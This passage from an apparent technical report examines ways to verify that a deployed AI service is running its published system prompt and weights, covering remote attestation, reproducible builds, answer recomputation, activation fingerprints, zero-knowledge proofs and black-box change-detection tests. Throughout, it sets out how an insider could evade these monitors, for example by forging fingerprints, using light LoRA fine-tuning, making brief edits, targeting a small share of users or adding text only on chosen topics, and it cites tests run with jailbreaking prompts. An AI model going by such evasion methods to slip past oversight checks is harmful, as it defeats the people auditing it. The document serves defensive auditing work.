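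Anthropic dates its entries, which let Willison trace a passage to November 19, 2025. The passage tells the model that it doesn't need to apologize to rude users. The Future of Life Institute counted one entry each for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in November 2025, and three by June 2026.

xAI has been less regular. In July 2025 it published two prompt changes on GitHub when it announced them, one of which stopped Grok from searching the web to learn its own surname. Willison (2025) noted that xAI later added three words to that instruction. But the institute found in June 2026 that xAI had last updated the repository in December 2025. Either xAI left its prompts alone for about five months or the repository fell behind, and readers couldn't tell which.

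The clearest mismatch involves one of the instructions xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts of July 2025, which told Grok not to be afraid to offend politically correct people. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noted that this instruction appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. He thought xAI was updating the repository by hand and recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. That would keep the published file current but still omit text that another program adds, as happened with the retired instructions.

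A company can also deliberately depart from its published prompt. *Claude Fable 5*'s system card, in a passage that *“Trust Us” Is Not a Control Surface* reproduces, says the hidden safeguards on AI-development requests could weaken answers by modifying the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity, or applying a small fine-tuned addition to its weights. None of these changes would have appeared in the published prompt.

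Publishing a prompt doesn't show that the service is using it, because the published and live copies are separate. An insider who makes Edit A in the live database does not change the public copy. The published files may also be incomplete by design. xAI's published files are templates, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, so software still has to fill in the blanks.

Customers who write their own prompts have a similar problem, because they may not see all the text the model receives. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API without supplying the date, and it answered correctly. He then added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, and it gave the right date in French. OpenAI was apparently adding text that he could not see.

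Asking a chatbot to recite its prompt is a weak way to check that it uses the published one. A chatbot with web search may produce a perfect match only because it found the published prompt online. Willison raised this possibility when a user obtained what looked like the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4. Failure to recite the prompt is also weak evidence. Grok 4 Heavy had at first appeared to be hiding its instructions, but Willison later thought the website might have failed to display the tags in them.

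### Testing whether a known prompt is in use

*Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin et al., 2025) describes a way to check a service's system prompt from the model's ordinary answers. The tester puts the same questions many times to the service and to the same model running the published prompt. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the tester measures the gap between the two groups' averages. The tester then shuffles the answers between the groups thousands of times, measuring the gap each time. If the original gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the two prompts probably differ. In the paper's experiments, even minor changes to a prompt could produce detectably different answers.

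The operator only has to publish the prompt and let the tester run the same model with it. The second requirement can be difficult to meet, because an API that adds hidden text or lacks the chatbot's tools may give different answers even though nobody has changed the prompt. With a 95% threshold, a tester who checks every day should also expect about 18 false alarms a year from a service that uses the published prompt.

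Testers are also likely to miss edits. A sentence about tax plans may have almost no effect on answers about cooking, so the tester has to ask about taxes. Edit B is even harder to detect because 99% of the service's answers come from the approved prompt.

### Remote attestation on Apple's servers

A server's hardware can give more direct evidence through remote attestation, in which it signs a statement of which software the server has loaded. The fullest public example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for the models on a phone or laptop. *Private Cloud Compute* describes the attestation process, which begins before a server handles any requests.

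1. Apple photographs the server's components at high resolution, seals the machine and inspects it again at the data center while an outside observer monitors the process. It then issues a certificate for keys that are tied to the server's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor.
2. As the server starts, its hardware measures the software by computing hashes. It runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server, and nobody can add more code while it is running.
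3. The server sends a signed statement containing the measurements, which the user's device can link to the server's public encryption key.
4. The user's device checks the certificate and looks for the measurements in Apple's public transparency log.
5. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it. If they don't, it sends nothing.

The last step enforces the check, much as a browser does when it rejects an unlogged certificate. An Apple engineer who wanted to alter the software that answers requests would need the company's signature on the new version and a permanent entry for it in the log. However, outsiders might have to wait to examine that version. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant update becomes available, whichever is sooner.

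Apple reduces the risk of later changes to a server's memory by leaving out debugging tools and remote shells, which let staff type commands on a distant machine. Even during an outage, its engineers get only a limited set of approved measurements and logs.

Apple also makes it hard to single out a particular user. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, and the software that distributes requests doesn't receive the sender's identity. This would obstruct a version of Edit B aimed at one person, such as a journalist.

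In June 2026, Apple began extending the system to Google's data centers, where it runs larger models built with technology from Google's Gemini. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a forger would have to defeat more than one vendor's hardware. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google machines in its fleet.

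Apple devices trust only software that Apple has approved, so a Google employee could not substitute another version without defeating these protections. An Apple insider with access to the approval process would still be a threat. Apple said the Google servers would gain the full set of protections gradually during a summer preview.

### What the measurements leave out

Apple designed the system to stop anyone, including its own staff, from reading users' data, but an insider who wants to slant answers may not need to change the measured code. Apple's description treats the code, the weights and the prompt differently.

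| Part of the service | Protection Apple describes | Promise of a public log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and serving software | Signed, measured and included in the attestation | Yes, for all code |
| Weights | The same integrity protection as the system files | None stated |
| Prompt and inference settings | The user's device sends them, encrypted, with the request | None stated |

To make Edit C, an insider would have to get past the integrity protection on the weights. But Apple's description doesn't establish that outsiders would see a new log entry if the insider got the altered weights approved.

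For Edit A, an insider might have to change the software on the user's device, because Apple says the device assembles the request. Apple does not explain which instructions the device writes and which, if any, a server adds. A server's attestation also would not reveal Edit D if the search service ran on other machines.

Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI features in WhatsApp, follow the same general pattern. Protected hardware measures the software, and the user's device checks the measurement before sending data. Their main purpose is also to protect private messages. In either system, measuring a software image covers the prompt or weights only if engineers include those files in the image or measure them separately. Otherwise an insider could replace them without changing the measurement.

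Google also sells this kind of protection to other companies. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) describe an option that lets Intel, instead of Google, check the evidence before a program receives its encryption keys. They do not say whether the evidence covers a customer's system prompt or weights.

An AI company could make the measurement cover the prompt by building the prompt into the measured image, but it would then have to issue a new image for every edit. A more practical design keeps the prompt outside the image and builds a rule into the measured software to load only prompts with a valid signature and log entry. An administrator couldn't remove the rule without changing the measurement. If the weights are encrypted, the company could release the decryption key only to servers whose attestation shows they are running the approved software.

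### Reproducible builds

Outsiders also can't confirm that the measured software contains such a rule just by reading its source code. The attestation contains a hash of the binary, the machine-readable file that a compiler produces from the source code and that the server runs. If an insider on the build team adds a few lines after review, the attestation will contain the correct hash of the altered program, but the reviewed source code won't show the change.

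A reproducible build makes it possible to catch this. The company publishes the source code, the exact versions of its build tools and the build instructions. Anyone can then repeat the build and should get an identical binary with the same hash. Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons, because a compiler may insert the build time or process files in a different order. Engineers have to remove every such difference before the hashes match.

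Apple promises to publish every production binary but only some of its security-critical source code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the whole system from source. They have to examine the binary itself, which takes longer than reading source code and makes small changes easier to miss. According to Lugani and Narjala, the version of Apple's system on Google's servers includes an open-source host stack, the software layer underneath Apple's. That should make this layer easier to inspect, but Lugani and Narjala do not say whether outsiders can reproduce the binary.

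A company could use reproducible builds internally without publishing any code. Two teams would build the same approved source on separate machines, and the release program would stop if the hashes of the two builds differed. An insider would then have to compromise both machines or get the change through review.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

Other methods check the model's answers. An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can run it on the same input and compare the answers. However, even identical models often give different answers, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they are processing together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it was set to always choose the most likely token.

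Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, measures the size of each disagreement. A model gives every possible next token i a score ℓᵢ. Many serving programs add a random number gᵢ to each score, multiplied by the temperature T, and choose the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

A short number called the seed determines all the random ones. If the service reveals its seed, the auditor can recreate them and calculate which token the approved model would have chosen. For each token in the answer, the auditor then computes

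δ = z(expected token) − z(token in the answer)

Suppose the trusted copy gives "lower" a total of 4.4 and "higher" a total of 4.3. If the answer contains "higher," δ is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If the total for "higher" were 2.2, δ would be 2.2. Several gaps that large would suggest the service had used a different model, prompt or setting. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with the range seen on honest servers.

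In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, Token-DiFR almost perfectly separated normal models from copies with weights reduced to 4-bit precision. On one model, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was harder to detect when the honest servers used two kinds of chips, because the normal variation was larger.

These tests simulated cost-cutting and faults, not political edits. To detect Edit A, the auditor would run the approved prompt and look for tokens in the service's answers that the prompt would be unlikely to produce. Most answers might still match. If one conversation in 1,000 is about taxes, a random sample needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of including at least one about taxes. If Edit B gives the biased sentence to only 1% of users, the sample needs about 300,000 answers for the same chance of including an affected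 one.

For a model with public weights, anyone can run this check by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the random numbers. Karvonen and colleagues tried it on several companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. Outsiders don't have the weights of most leading commercial models, so the company that owns the model would have to run the check itself or give an auditor protected access.

### Fingerprints of the computation

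A slanted prompt can alter a model's internal calculations even when the answer looks ordinary. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check answers. As the service generates text, it saves the 128 largest values from the model's last internal layer once every 32 tokens and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. An auditor then runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model, recomputes the values and counts the mismatches. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least.

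Ong and colleagues tested three altered prompts. One made the model advertise a vitamin supplement in conversations about health, another told it to avoid homelessness and poverty, and the third told it to praise tacos. They set the limit at 38 mismatches out of 128. Unaltered runs on different chips and software produced at most 28 mismatches, while the altered prompts produced at least 95 for the supplement prompt, 74 for the avoidance prompt and 67 for the taco prompt. The method classified every case correctly, including those with different models.

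The vitamin prompt resembles Edit A because it was meant to affect answers on only one subject. If one added sentence reliably changed the fingerprint on every subject, about 300 random answers would be enough to find Edit B. But Ong and colleagues warn that minor prompt changes and slight fine-tuning are much harder to detect than the changes they tested. Adding one sentence to a prompt of several thousand words may be such a change, and so may the light fine-tuning in Edit C.

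A careful insider could also produce valid fingerprints for a biased answer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a service can generate text by any means, then run it through the approved model to compute the fingerprints. The fingerprints would match because the auditor does the same calculation on the same text. The insider would have to change the serving software as well as the prompt, and attestation might reveal that. Token-DiFR is more resistant to this attack because it checks whether each token the service chose is consistent with the approved model.

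Karvonen and colleagues also propose a fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which detected 4-bit weights from just two output tokens. It checks the model's internal calculation but not the choice of tokens, so the same trick should work against it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Both methods require the auditor to have access to a copy of the weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its approved weights. For each answer it wants to prove, it then produces a proof that those weights and the stated input gave that answer. Anyone can check the proof, and forging one would require breaking the underlying cryptography.

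This would be strong evidence that Edit C had not occurred, since the altered weights wouldn't match the commitment. It would not reveal Edit A by itself, because the proof would correctly show that the approved weights had processed an input containing the biased sentence. To detect Edit A, the proof would also have to link the system prompt to its approved log entry.

The main obstacle is speed. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) reports that the zkLLM system takes about 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights on 2,048 tokens. Ordinary generation takes less than 0.1 seconds per token. Ong and colleagues estimate that zkLLM would need 23 days to produce a proof for a 2,000-token answer and another 18 days to check it. Karvonen and colleagues cite the same times but assign the 18 days to proving and the 23 to making commitments.

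Both estimates are probably too high for an audit, because they multiply the proving time for one run by the number of tokens. An auditor can put a finished answer through the model in a single run, so one proof might cover the whole text. The company should also have to commit to its weights only once, as long as they don't change. Even so, a proof that takes many minutes is too slow for checking each reply in a live chat.

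*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of the model separately and links the proofs with hashes, so the proofs can be generated in parallel. Wang projects that proving would take about 14 minutes for a model with only 124 million weights, or 2 minutes with 12 graphics processors, and presents the system as a tool for audits and high-stakes decisions.

### What the operator has to provide

None of these checks on answers works if the operator refuses to help, except when the weights are public.

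| Method | What the operator provides | What the auditor needs | Extra work for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Seed, complete input and settings | Trusted copy of the model | Almost none |
| TOPLOC | Fingerprints and complete input | Trusted copy of the model | 0.26 milliseconds per token in one test |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Commitment to the weights and a proof | The commitment, the proof and the input or a commitment to it | Minutes or more per run |

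The complete input is the hardest item to trust. If an insider who controls the records gave the auditor the approved prompt without the biased sentence, Token-DiFR would show unexplained tokens. But if the insider included the sentence, every token would match. The auditor therefore has to compare the input with the prompt log before recomputing anything.

The auditor should also choose which answers to check, and do so after the service has committed to them. Otherwise an insider could leave out the conversations about taxes, or switch off the biased prompt for conversations the auditor was going to examine. Users could supply their own copies of answers, which would stop the operator from replacing the text later.

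Privacy limits this kind of sampling. Apple's servers delete each user's request and the answer after replying, so an auditor has no stored conversations to recompute. An auditor could send test questions instead, but would have to guess which subjects the insider had targeted.

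## Testing outputs for any change at all

Without the provider's help, a customer can still send the same questions to an endpoint (an address where a provider serves one model) every week and compare the answers. The answers will vary even if nothing has changed, because the software picks tokens partly at random, so the customer has to test whether they vary more than chance would explain.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a change in outputs as a two-sample test. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the endpoint gave answer y to question x last week, and Q(y | x) the probability that it does so today. The tester collects answers from both times and reports a change only if they differ by an amount that would be very unlikely if P and Q were equal. The tester chooses the false-alarm rate in advance, often 5% or 1%. The test's power, which is its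 chance of detecting a real change, depends on the size of the change and the number of answers.

Last week's answers are a poor reference if the insider made the edit a month ago. A tester with a trusted copy of the model can compare the endpoint's answers with that copy's instead.

### Why identical requests get different answers

The serving software uses the temperature T to turn the model's score zᵢ for each possible next token i into a probability:

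P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the only possible next tokens are "lower," with a score of 2, and "higher," with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "lower" is 73%. This rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. A log probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of the probability at a temperature of 1, which is −0.31 for "lower." Some providers return the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer.

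Even at a temperature of zero, rounding differences can change a model's answers. The number of requests that a server processes together, called the batch size, can affect the order in which a chip adds up long lists of numbers, and a different order can give a different rounded total. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, in a post that Willison quotes, named varying server load as the main reason that nearly all endpoints give inconsistent results.

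Tiny differences in the scores can change which of two closely scored tokens is chosen, after which the rest of the answer may diverge. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a widely used serving program, gave 18 different outputs in 50 trials of one test prompt in its normal mode. *CoRun* (2026) notes that answers can differ even when users fix the sampling settings and the random seed. A tester therefore has to measure the ordinary variation before treating any difference as a sign of a change.

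### Model Equality Testing

The test that Gao and colleagues recommend compares whole answers, position by position. For two answers y and y′ to the same question, it counts the positions at which they have the same token:

k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

Here 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The test then estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), where E is an average over pairs of answers:

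MMD = E[k(two answers from P)] + E[k(two answers from Q)] − 2 · E[k(one answer from each)]

Suppose two of last week's answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two of today's, but an old answer and a new one match at only 17. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. If nothing had changed, the distance would be close to zero. To judge whether 6 is large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets, as in the test by Levin and colleagues.

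Gao and colleagues asked five open models to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia, then tried to detect copies that had less precise weights or added a hidden watermark to their text. With an average of ten answers per passage, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training examples were computer code, which has little to do with encyclopedia articles. An insider who makes Edit C by ordinary fine-tuning may therefore find it hard to confine the effects to one subject.

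In the summer of 2024, the same researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released, some by about as much as a completely different model would. Each audit cost less than $1.

Counting matches by position makes the MMD test sensitive to trivial changes, since one extra character at the start shifts everything after it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found an endpoint that left out the space at the beginning of each answer. The test flagged this endpoint in every trial, but in only 21% of trials after the researchers restored the space.

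### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues' own method uses a trusted copy of the model to measure how typical the endpoint's answers are. The tester sends each question to the endpoint once and to the copy 100 times, then uses the copy to score all 101 answers. The copy ranks each token in an answer among all possible next tokens, with 1 for the most likely, and the answer's score is the average logarithm of those ranks. An answer made of predictable tokens gets a low score.

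For question i, let sᵢ be the score of the endpoint's answer and sᵢⱼ the scores of the copy's m answers. The tester computes the share of the copy's answers that score lower, splitting ties at random with a number Uᵢ between 0 and 1:

rᵢ = (1/m) · ( Σⱼ 1{sᵢ > sᵢⱼ} + Uᵢ · Σⱼ 1{sᵢ = sᵢⱼ} )

If the endpoint runs the same model as the copy, with the same prompt and settings, rᵢ is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One value of 0.97 means nothing, but 30 values above 0.95 among 100 questions would be very suspicious. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how unevenly the n values are spread, after sorting them from smallest to largest as r₍₁₎ to r₍ₙ₎:

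ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ )²

Zhu and colleagues tested hidden system prompts by adding one of three jailbreaking prompts, which tell a model to ignore its safety rules, to each of two open models. They varied the share of affected requests from none to all and averaged the test's power over that range. The average was between 0.858 and 0.895 in all six cases. If power jumped from near zero to near one, an average of 0.89 would put the jump at about 11% of requests. Edit B affects 1% of users, so a test with 100 questions would include about one altered answer, or none if all the questions came from one unaffected account.

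Jailbreaking prompts also change a model's manner far more than a sentence about tax plans would, so these figures are probably too optimistic for Edit A. The test had almost no power to detect 8-bit rounding of the weights in two models, so it can miss small changes.

Like Token-DiFR, the method needs a trusted copy of the model, so outsiders can use it only on models with public weights. The questions came from real ChatGPT conversations, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider or an insider to recognize the test and send those requests to the approved version.

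### Logprob tracking

Logprobs carry much more information than the chosen token does. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send an endpoint the single letter "x," ask for one token in reply and record the logprobs of the likeliest tokens. They repeat this several times in each of two periods. If āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are the average logprobs of token i in the two periods, and n is the number of different tokens seen, the test statistic is

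S = (1/n) · Σᵢ | āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾ |

Suppose three tokens have average logprobs of −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 one day and −0.6, −1.3 and −3.3 the next. S, the average absolute difference, is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2. Shuffling the measurements between the two days and recomputing S shows whether 0.2 is unusual for that endpoint.

To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and made 58 versions of each, 290 in all, by changing only the weights. They trained some versions further, on as little as one example. In others, they added random noise to the weights or removed some of them.

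Over the whole benchmark, logprob tracking had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.915. This is the chance that a randomly chosen comparison involving an altered model gets a higher value of S than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Because the AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, it does not show how many changes a tester would catch at a particular false-alarm rate, such as 1%.

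| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. All three methods performed poorly at detecting changes made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights. In one model, a single step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. An insider making Edit C could choose LoRA for this reason, although a stronger effect on the answers would require more steps and leave a larger trace.

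Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year across all endpoints. Thirty-four of these affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. The 14 xAI endpoints had one suspected change, and OpenAI's 19 had none.

Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details.

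The method also works only if providers return logprobs. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, did so. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens on its GPT-4.1 models when made through OpenRouter, so the one-token version of the test became impossible there.

### Border inputs

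Many of the same researchers later found a way to get similar sensitivity without logprobs. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for border inputs, which are prompts that leave the model almost exactly undecided between two or more first tokens. If the leading two tokens have scores that differ by d, and the rest can be ignored, the probability of the higher-scoring one is

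p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

When the scores are tied, p is 50% at any temperature. Suppose a slight change to the weights moves d from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises only to 50.25%, and a tester would need a huge number of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, p rises to 99.995%, so a model that used to pick each of two tokens half the time now picks the same one almost every time.

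The paper proves a general version of this. For a small change to the weights in direction h, the ease of detection depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR² = (1/T²) · hᵀ Jᵀ Σ J h

J describes how the weights affect the token scores, and Σ = diag(p) − ppᵀ describes how widely the probabilities p are spread over the tokens. If one token leads, Σ shrinks faster than T² as the temperature T falls, so the ratio goes to zero and small changes become undetectable. If two or more tokens tie for the lead, Σ does not vanish, and the ratio grows without limit for almost every direction of change. Exact ties should be very rare in theory, but the researchers found many in practice, which they attribute to rounding and serving noise.

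Their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), sends thousands of very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that give more than one answer. It records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference. The simplest rule for later checks would be to report a change whenever a token appears in one set of answers but not in the other. With two tied tokens and three new answers, however, all three will be the same 25% of the time even if nothing has changed. B3IT therefore averages over the five prompts a measure called total variation distance:

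TV = ½ · Σᵢ | pᵢ − qᵢ |

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of token i in the reference answers and the new answers. A tie that collapses to a single token gives a distance of 0.5.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at that cost. B3IT was nearly as accurate as logprob tracking on the same nine models.

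The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog directly corroborates one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. In a wider search, the method worked on most endpoints, finding border inputs on 78% of 131. It failed on two that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the first token. This could seriously limit its use on commercial models that hide their reasoning.

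### A test for resold access

Many customers buy access to models through relays, companies that pass requests on to the original provider but could secretly substitute a cheaper model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test that asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Models choose some options more often than others, and the pattern differs from one model to another.

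The tester asks five questions 50 times each and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service. For each question, a chi-squared statistic adds up the differences over both sets of answers and every option:

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

Each statistic gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed. The test then combines the J p-values in a way that lets one strong result stand out:

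C = (1/J) · Σⱼ tan(π(½ − pⱼ)), and the combined p-value is ½ − arctan(C)/π

If four questions give p-values of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined value is about 0.005, low enough to report a difference at the usual 5% or 1% level.

Miao and colleagues tried the test on every pairing of 16 current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and it clearly distinguished substitutes from the real model. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs they analyzed.

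They also kept the model the same and changed its system prompt or settings. After minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, the test found no difference in at least 69% of audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the other three models, some minor changes often triggered the test. Large changes, such as giving the model a persona, always triggered it for GPT-6 Sol, but Claude and DeepSeek Flash passed every audit after some of them. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that nobody has edited the prompt.

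### Whether the tests would catch a prompt edit

The low costs and high AUCs of logprob tracking and B3IT come from experiments on altered weights, so they apply most directly to Edit C. The B3IT paper lists system prompt changes among its detection targets, but its benchmark includes none. The results should still carry over to some extent, because the system prompt is part of the input to every answer. Changing it should shift the output probabilities at least slightly, even when the question is only the letter "x." It is an open question whether a single added sentence would shift them by more than the ordinary noise.

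*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on detecting prompt edits from outputs, although its test was meant to ignore prompts. The study kept the weights of five small open models fixed and added a system prompt where there had been none. It counted each alarm as a false accusation, because the provider would still have been serving the right model, but someone looking for prompt edits would count the same alarm as a successful detection.

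| System prompt added | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | Tool-choice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 models flagged | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service instructions, about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Wang and colleagues devised the tool-choice test, which offers a model several equivalent tools, such as three calendars, and counts how often it picks each. The test caught every substituted model in their trials but is mostly unaffected by prompts, so a tester could run it alongside a test of the text. An alarm from the text test alone would suggest a change to the prompt or the settings. But adding a system prompt where there was none may affect a model more than adding one sentence to a prompt of several thousand words.

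A single added sentence can have a large effect on some tasks. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, studied how to recognize a stolen system prompt from a chatbot's answers. The choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in the answers. On one task with short answers, adding a sentence that asked for a formal tone cut the AUC for recognizing the prompt from 0.978 to 0.547, close to chance. That sentence affected the style of every answer, but an instruction about one party's tax plan might change only answers about taxes.

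Wang and colleagues also used a much simpler check that could catch Edit A. Many providers report how many tokens each request contained, because they charge by the token. If a customer sends 40 tokens and the provider reports 65, the provider has added 25. Of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, 44% did not match the model's official format, and some of these had hidden system prompts. A sudden rise of 20 tokens in every request would strongly suggest an added sentence. The check would miss the edit if the insider also deleted text of the same length, or if the provider left its own text out of the count.

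The tester also has to test a service that the edit affects. The Grok edit of May 2025 changed the prompt of the bot that replies to posts on X. Customers who use Grok through xAI's developer endpoint supply their own instructions, and that endpoint need not include the reply bot's prompt. Hourly logprob tests of the endpoint could therefore have missed the whole incident. They would be more useful against Edit C, provided that both services used the same weights.

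Testing a consumer chatbot directly is harder. Its users usually can't set the temperature or see logprobs, and its prompt may include the date, which would change the model's input every day even if nobody edited the prompt. The tester would have to compare text instead. Edit D would also escape most of these tests, because their questions don't make the model search the web.

Short edits are also harder to detect. In their survey, Chauvin and colleagues compared each day's 24 hourly measurements with the previous day's. A three-hour edit would affect only three of the 24, so it would move the daily average one-eighth as far as a permanent edit. The B3IT survey counted only changes that lasted at least four days. Both settings suit customers who worry that a model has been quietly replaced, but xAI's May edit had visible effects for only a few hours.

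### False alarms and small groups of users

When tests are frequent, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so a 1% false-alarm rate per test would produce about 88 false alarms per endpoint each year. For 189 endpoints, that would be more than 16,000, far too many to investigate.

Chauvin and colleagues avoided such false alarms in their logprob survey by reporting a change only when S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0. A threshold this high must miss some small changes. A tester could instead repeat any suspicious test on fresh answers and report a change only if the second test also fails. If the two tests were independent, the 88 false alarms would fall to about one a year. The second test would miss an edit that the insider had already undone, so the tester should keep the answers that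 caused the first alarm.

For Edit B, the number of accounts matters more than the number of questions. If the service assigns each account independently, the chance that n accounts include at least one affected one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This first reaches 95% at n = 299, hence the earlier estimate of about 300 accounts. Asking even a million questions from one unaffected account would not reveal the change.

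Even if the 299 accounts include an affected one, the tester still has to find it. Pooling all the answers could hide a single affected account, so each account needs its own test. On average, about three accounts would be affected. At a 1% false-alarm rate, about three unaffected accounts would also raise an alarm by chance, so about half the alarms would be false even if the test caught every affected account. A further round of questions to the six or so flagged accounts should separate the affected ones from the false alarms.

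Instead of relying on luck, a company can place a test account in every experimental group, as long as a check on the assignment rules confirms that the list of groups is complete.

### Exact comparison inside the company

The company can also remove most of the random variation that makes statistical tests necessary. If it fixes the random seed and makes the model's calculations repeatable, the live service should give exactly the same output as a trusted server running the approved files. Any difference then means that something has changed, whether an insider edited the prompt or a routing fault like Anthropic's in 2025 sent the request to the wrong machine.

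A company could set up such a check in four steps:

1. At each approved release, engineers run a few hundred questions on an isolated server with fixed seeds, a fixed date and fixed notes about the user. They store the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, or a hash of those scores.
2. At irregular times, a program sends the same questions through the live service, using test accounts in every experimental group.
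3. The program compares the live scores with the stored ones.
4. If they differ, staff compare the complete input and the hashes of the loaded files to find out which part changed.

Comparing scores is much more sensitive than comparing text. With Edit A, the added sentence enters the calculation for every question, so the scores for a question about cooking would almost certainly change in their last digits even if the answer stayed the same, and that one question might be enough to detect the edit. An insider could avoid detection by that question by having the software insert the sentence only when a user mentions taxes, so the test questions should cover the subjects that someone might want to influence.

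Making the calculations repeatable used to slow the service considerably. The usual method forces the chip to add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the Thinking Machines version had an overhead of about 61.5%, which SGLang's developers reduced to about 34%. LMSYS still recommended the SGLang version mainly for debugging. The slowdown can be greater when a batch mixes ordinary and repeatable requests. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which a single request that needed repeatable results slowed the rest of its batch and cut the server's output by 56%.

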